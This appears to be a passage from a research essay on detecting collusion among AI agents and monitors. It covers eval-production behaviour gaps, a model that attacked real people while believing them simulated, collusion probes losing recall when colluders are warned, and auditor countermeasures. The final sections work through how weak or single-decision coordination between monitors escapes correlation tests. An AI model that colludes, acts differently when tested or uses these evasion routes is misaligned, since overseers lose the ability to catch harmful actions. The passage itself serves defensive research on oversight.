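Models can behave worse in tests than in real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' decisions in safety evaluations with similar decisions in real use, and all six did worse in the evaluations. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it what the evaluation measured substantially raised its success rate if the description was correct and substantially lowered it if the description was wrong. An auditor who calibrates on test runs could therefore misjudge honest agents as well as colluding ones.

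Models can also mistake reality for a test. During a security evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 attempted an attack on real people unconnected to the task. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation and found that the model often reasoned, without valid grounds, that its targets were simulated. They advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model believes it is in a simulation.

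*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports from AISI's tests that many of the properties that let monitors catch misbehaving models are weakening, some faster than expected. None of these studies measured whether agents become less dependent on one another when they recognise a test.

### Collusion probes that agents know about

Das and colleagues (2026) studied how collusion probes perform when agents know about them. According to the summary in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, a probe's AUROC barely changed when colluders were warned, but it caught fewer of them at a fixed threshold.

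*What Do Collusion Probes Read?* repeated the test with its own monitor, keeping the original threshold. The monitor caught 87 percent of collusion attempts when agents were not warned, 71 percent when they were, and 55 percent when the colluders were also told to avoid detection. False alarms fell almost to zero because the scores of both honest and colluding agents had dropped.

A monitor's recall can fall while its AUROC stays the same. In an invented example, honest runs have normally distributed scores with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so a threshold of 2.33 gives false alarms in 1 percent of them. Collusion runs have normally distributed scores with mean 3.46 and the same standard deviation, so the monitor catches 87 percent of them. If every score falls by 1, the monitor catches only 55 percent of collusion runs and gives false alarms in 0.04 percent of honest runs. The AUROC remains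 0.99 because the order of the scores has not changed, and lowering the threshold to 1.33 restores the original performance.

In the experiment, resetting the threshold recovered much but not all of the loss. The agents tried to avoid detection only because their prompts told them to. Agents that had learned to do so in training might be harder to catch.

Tests of independence are less vulnerable to this kind of shift, because adding a constant to an agent's outputs does not change their correlations with other agents' outputs. But a warning might also make outputs less variable or change how agents respond to the task, which would alter the correlations between honest agents. If the auditor warns agents in only some rounds, the warning can create dependence between their outputs.

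### What the auditor can do

An auditor has three main ways to limit the effects of adaptation:

| Approach | What it helps with | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Secret, random timing | Agents that behave well on known test dates | Tests that agents recognise from their content |
| Audits of ordinary logs | Agents that recognise artificial tasks | Tasks the auditor did not randomise, and harm that has already happened |
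| Recalibration | Shifts that affect honest and colluding agents alike | Collusion that stops during the audit |

If the auditor tests at random times, the chance of a test should be the same in every round, so that agents learn nothing from how long they have waited. Ortner and colleagues' main results still hold when the test date is random in this way. Coordination may still be rare under random timing, but a permanent programme can sample it. If agents coordinate in 30 of 30,000 rounds and the auditor secretly examines a random tenth of all rounds, the sample has a 96 percent chance of including at least one coordinated round. A correlation test would probably miss it, but a close reading of the agents' messages and actions might find it.

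Ordinary logs contain far more rounds, and the auditor can choose which to examine. Suppose two agents match in 1,000 of a million logged rounds and are otherwise independent. Their overall correlation is 0.001, below the maximum test's threshold of about 0.005 for 200 agents. If the auditor narrows the search to 5,000 high-stakes rounds that include all 1,000, the correlation rises to 0.2, above the new threshold of 0.067.

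An auditor might instead build test tasks by replaying logged conversations to new agents. In EvalDetectBench, the model that wrote a conversation affected how much the conversation looked like ordinary use, even after the researchers regenerated the last nine messages. Tasks built this way may therefore still carry traces of the model that wrote the original conversation. The benchmark's public conversations are also unlikely to match any one company's traffic.

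The detection threshold must be recalibrated on honest runs whenever the task changes, with or without a warning. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* set a threshold for a 1 percent false alarm rate on one task and applied it to another. The actual rate was 2.5 percent when the threshold was set on committee discussions and applied to code review, and 4.0 percent in the other direction.

The auditor can also compare announced audits with logs from similar tasks. With 1,000 rounds of each, the difference between a pair's correlation in the audits and its correlation in the logs has a standard deviation of about 0.045 if the agents are independent in both. A correlation near zero in the audits and 0.3 in the logs would be strong evidence that the pair behaves differently when tested. Like the missing bids in Tsuchiura, this change would itself be a reason to investigate, although honest agents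 can also change their behaviour in tests.

### When weak coordination still pays

Colluders who coordinate more weakly are harder to detect, but they usually gain less. Ghanem describes this as a trade-off between how many bits of hidden information agents pass per round and how far their behaviour departs from honest behaviour. The theory predicts that a detector does no better than chance below some rate of hidden information.

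The trade-off limits the damage per round, but not always the total damage. For two normally distributed bids with correlation ρ, the seller's loss is proportional to $1-\sqrt{1-\rho}$, which is roughly ρ/2 when ρ is small. The number of rounds needed to detect the correlation grows as 1/ρ². Halving a weak correlation therefore roughly halves the loss per round but quadruples the time to detection. The next table uses the maximum test with 200 agents and gives losses relative to the loss in a round in which the two bids are identical.

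| Correlation | Loss per round | Rounds for even odds of an alarm | Total loss by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.23 | 140 | 32 |
| 0.2 | 0.11 | 560 | 59 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 2,200 | 114 |

The seller loses more to the stronger coordination over a fixed 100 rounds. An operator can therefore limit the seller's total loss by not letting the same agents work together for long. If honest agents are correlated, as on Ethereum, collusion that produces less correlation than theirs can continue indefinitely.

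Weak dependence can also do disproportionate harm when safety relies on monitors not failing together. If two monitors each miss 1 percent of flawed submissions independently, both miss the same flawed submission about once in 10,000. A correlation of 0.1 between their misses raises this to about 11 in 10,000. Over 2,200 flawed submissions, the correlated pair would jointly miss two or three on average. But among 19,900 pairs of independent monitors, about 30 would jointly miss three or more by chance, so the auditor could not single out the correlated pair.

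The trade-off fails most when a single decision matters. Two monitors that agree to approve one dangerous submission need to share only one bit. A test of their correlation over thousands of other submissions would have almost no chance of detecting that agreement, however much harm the approval caused.
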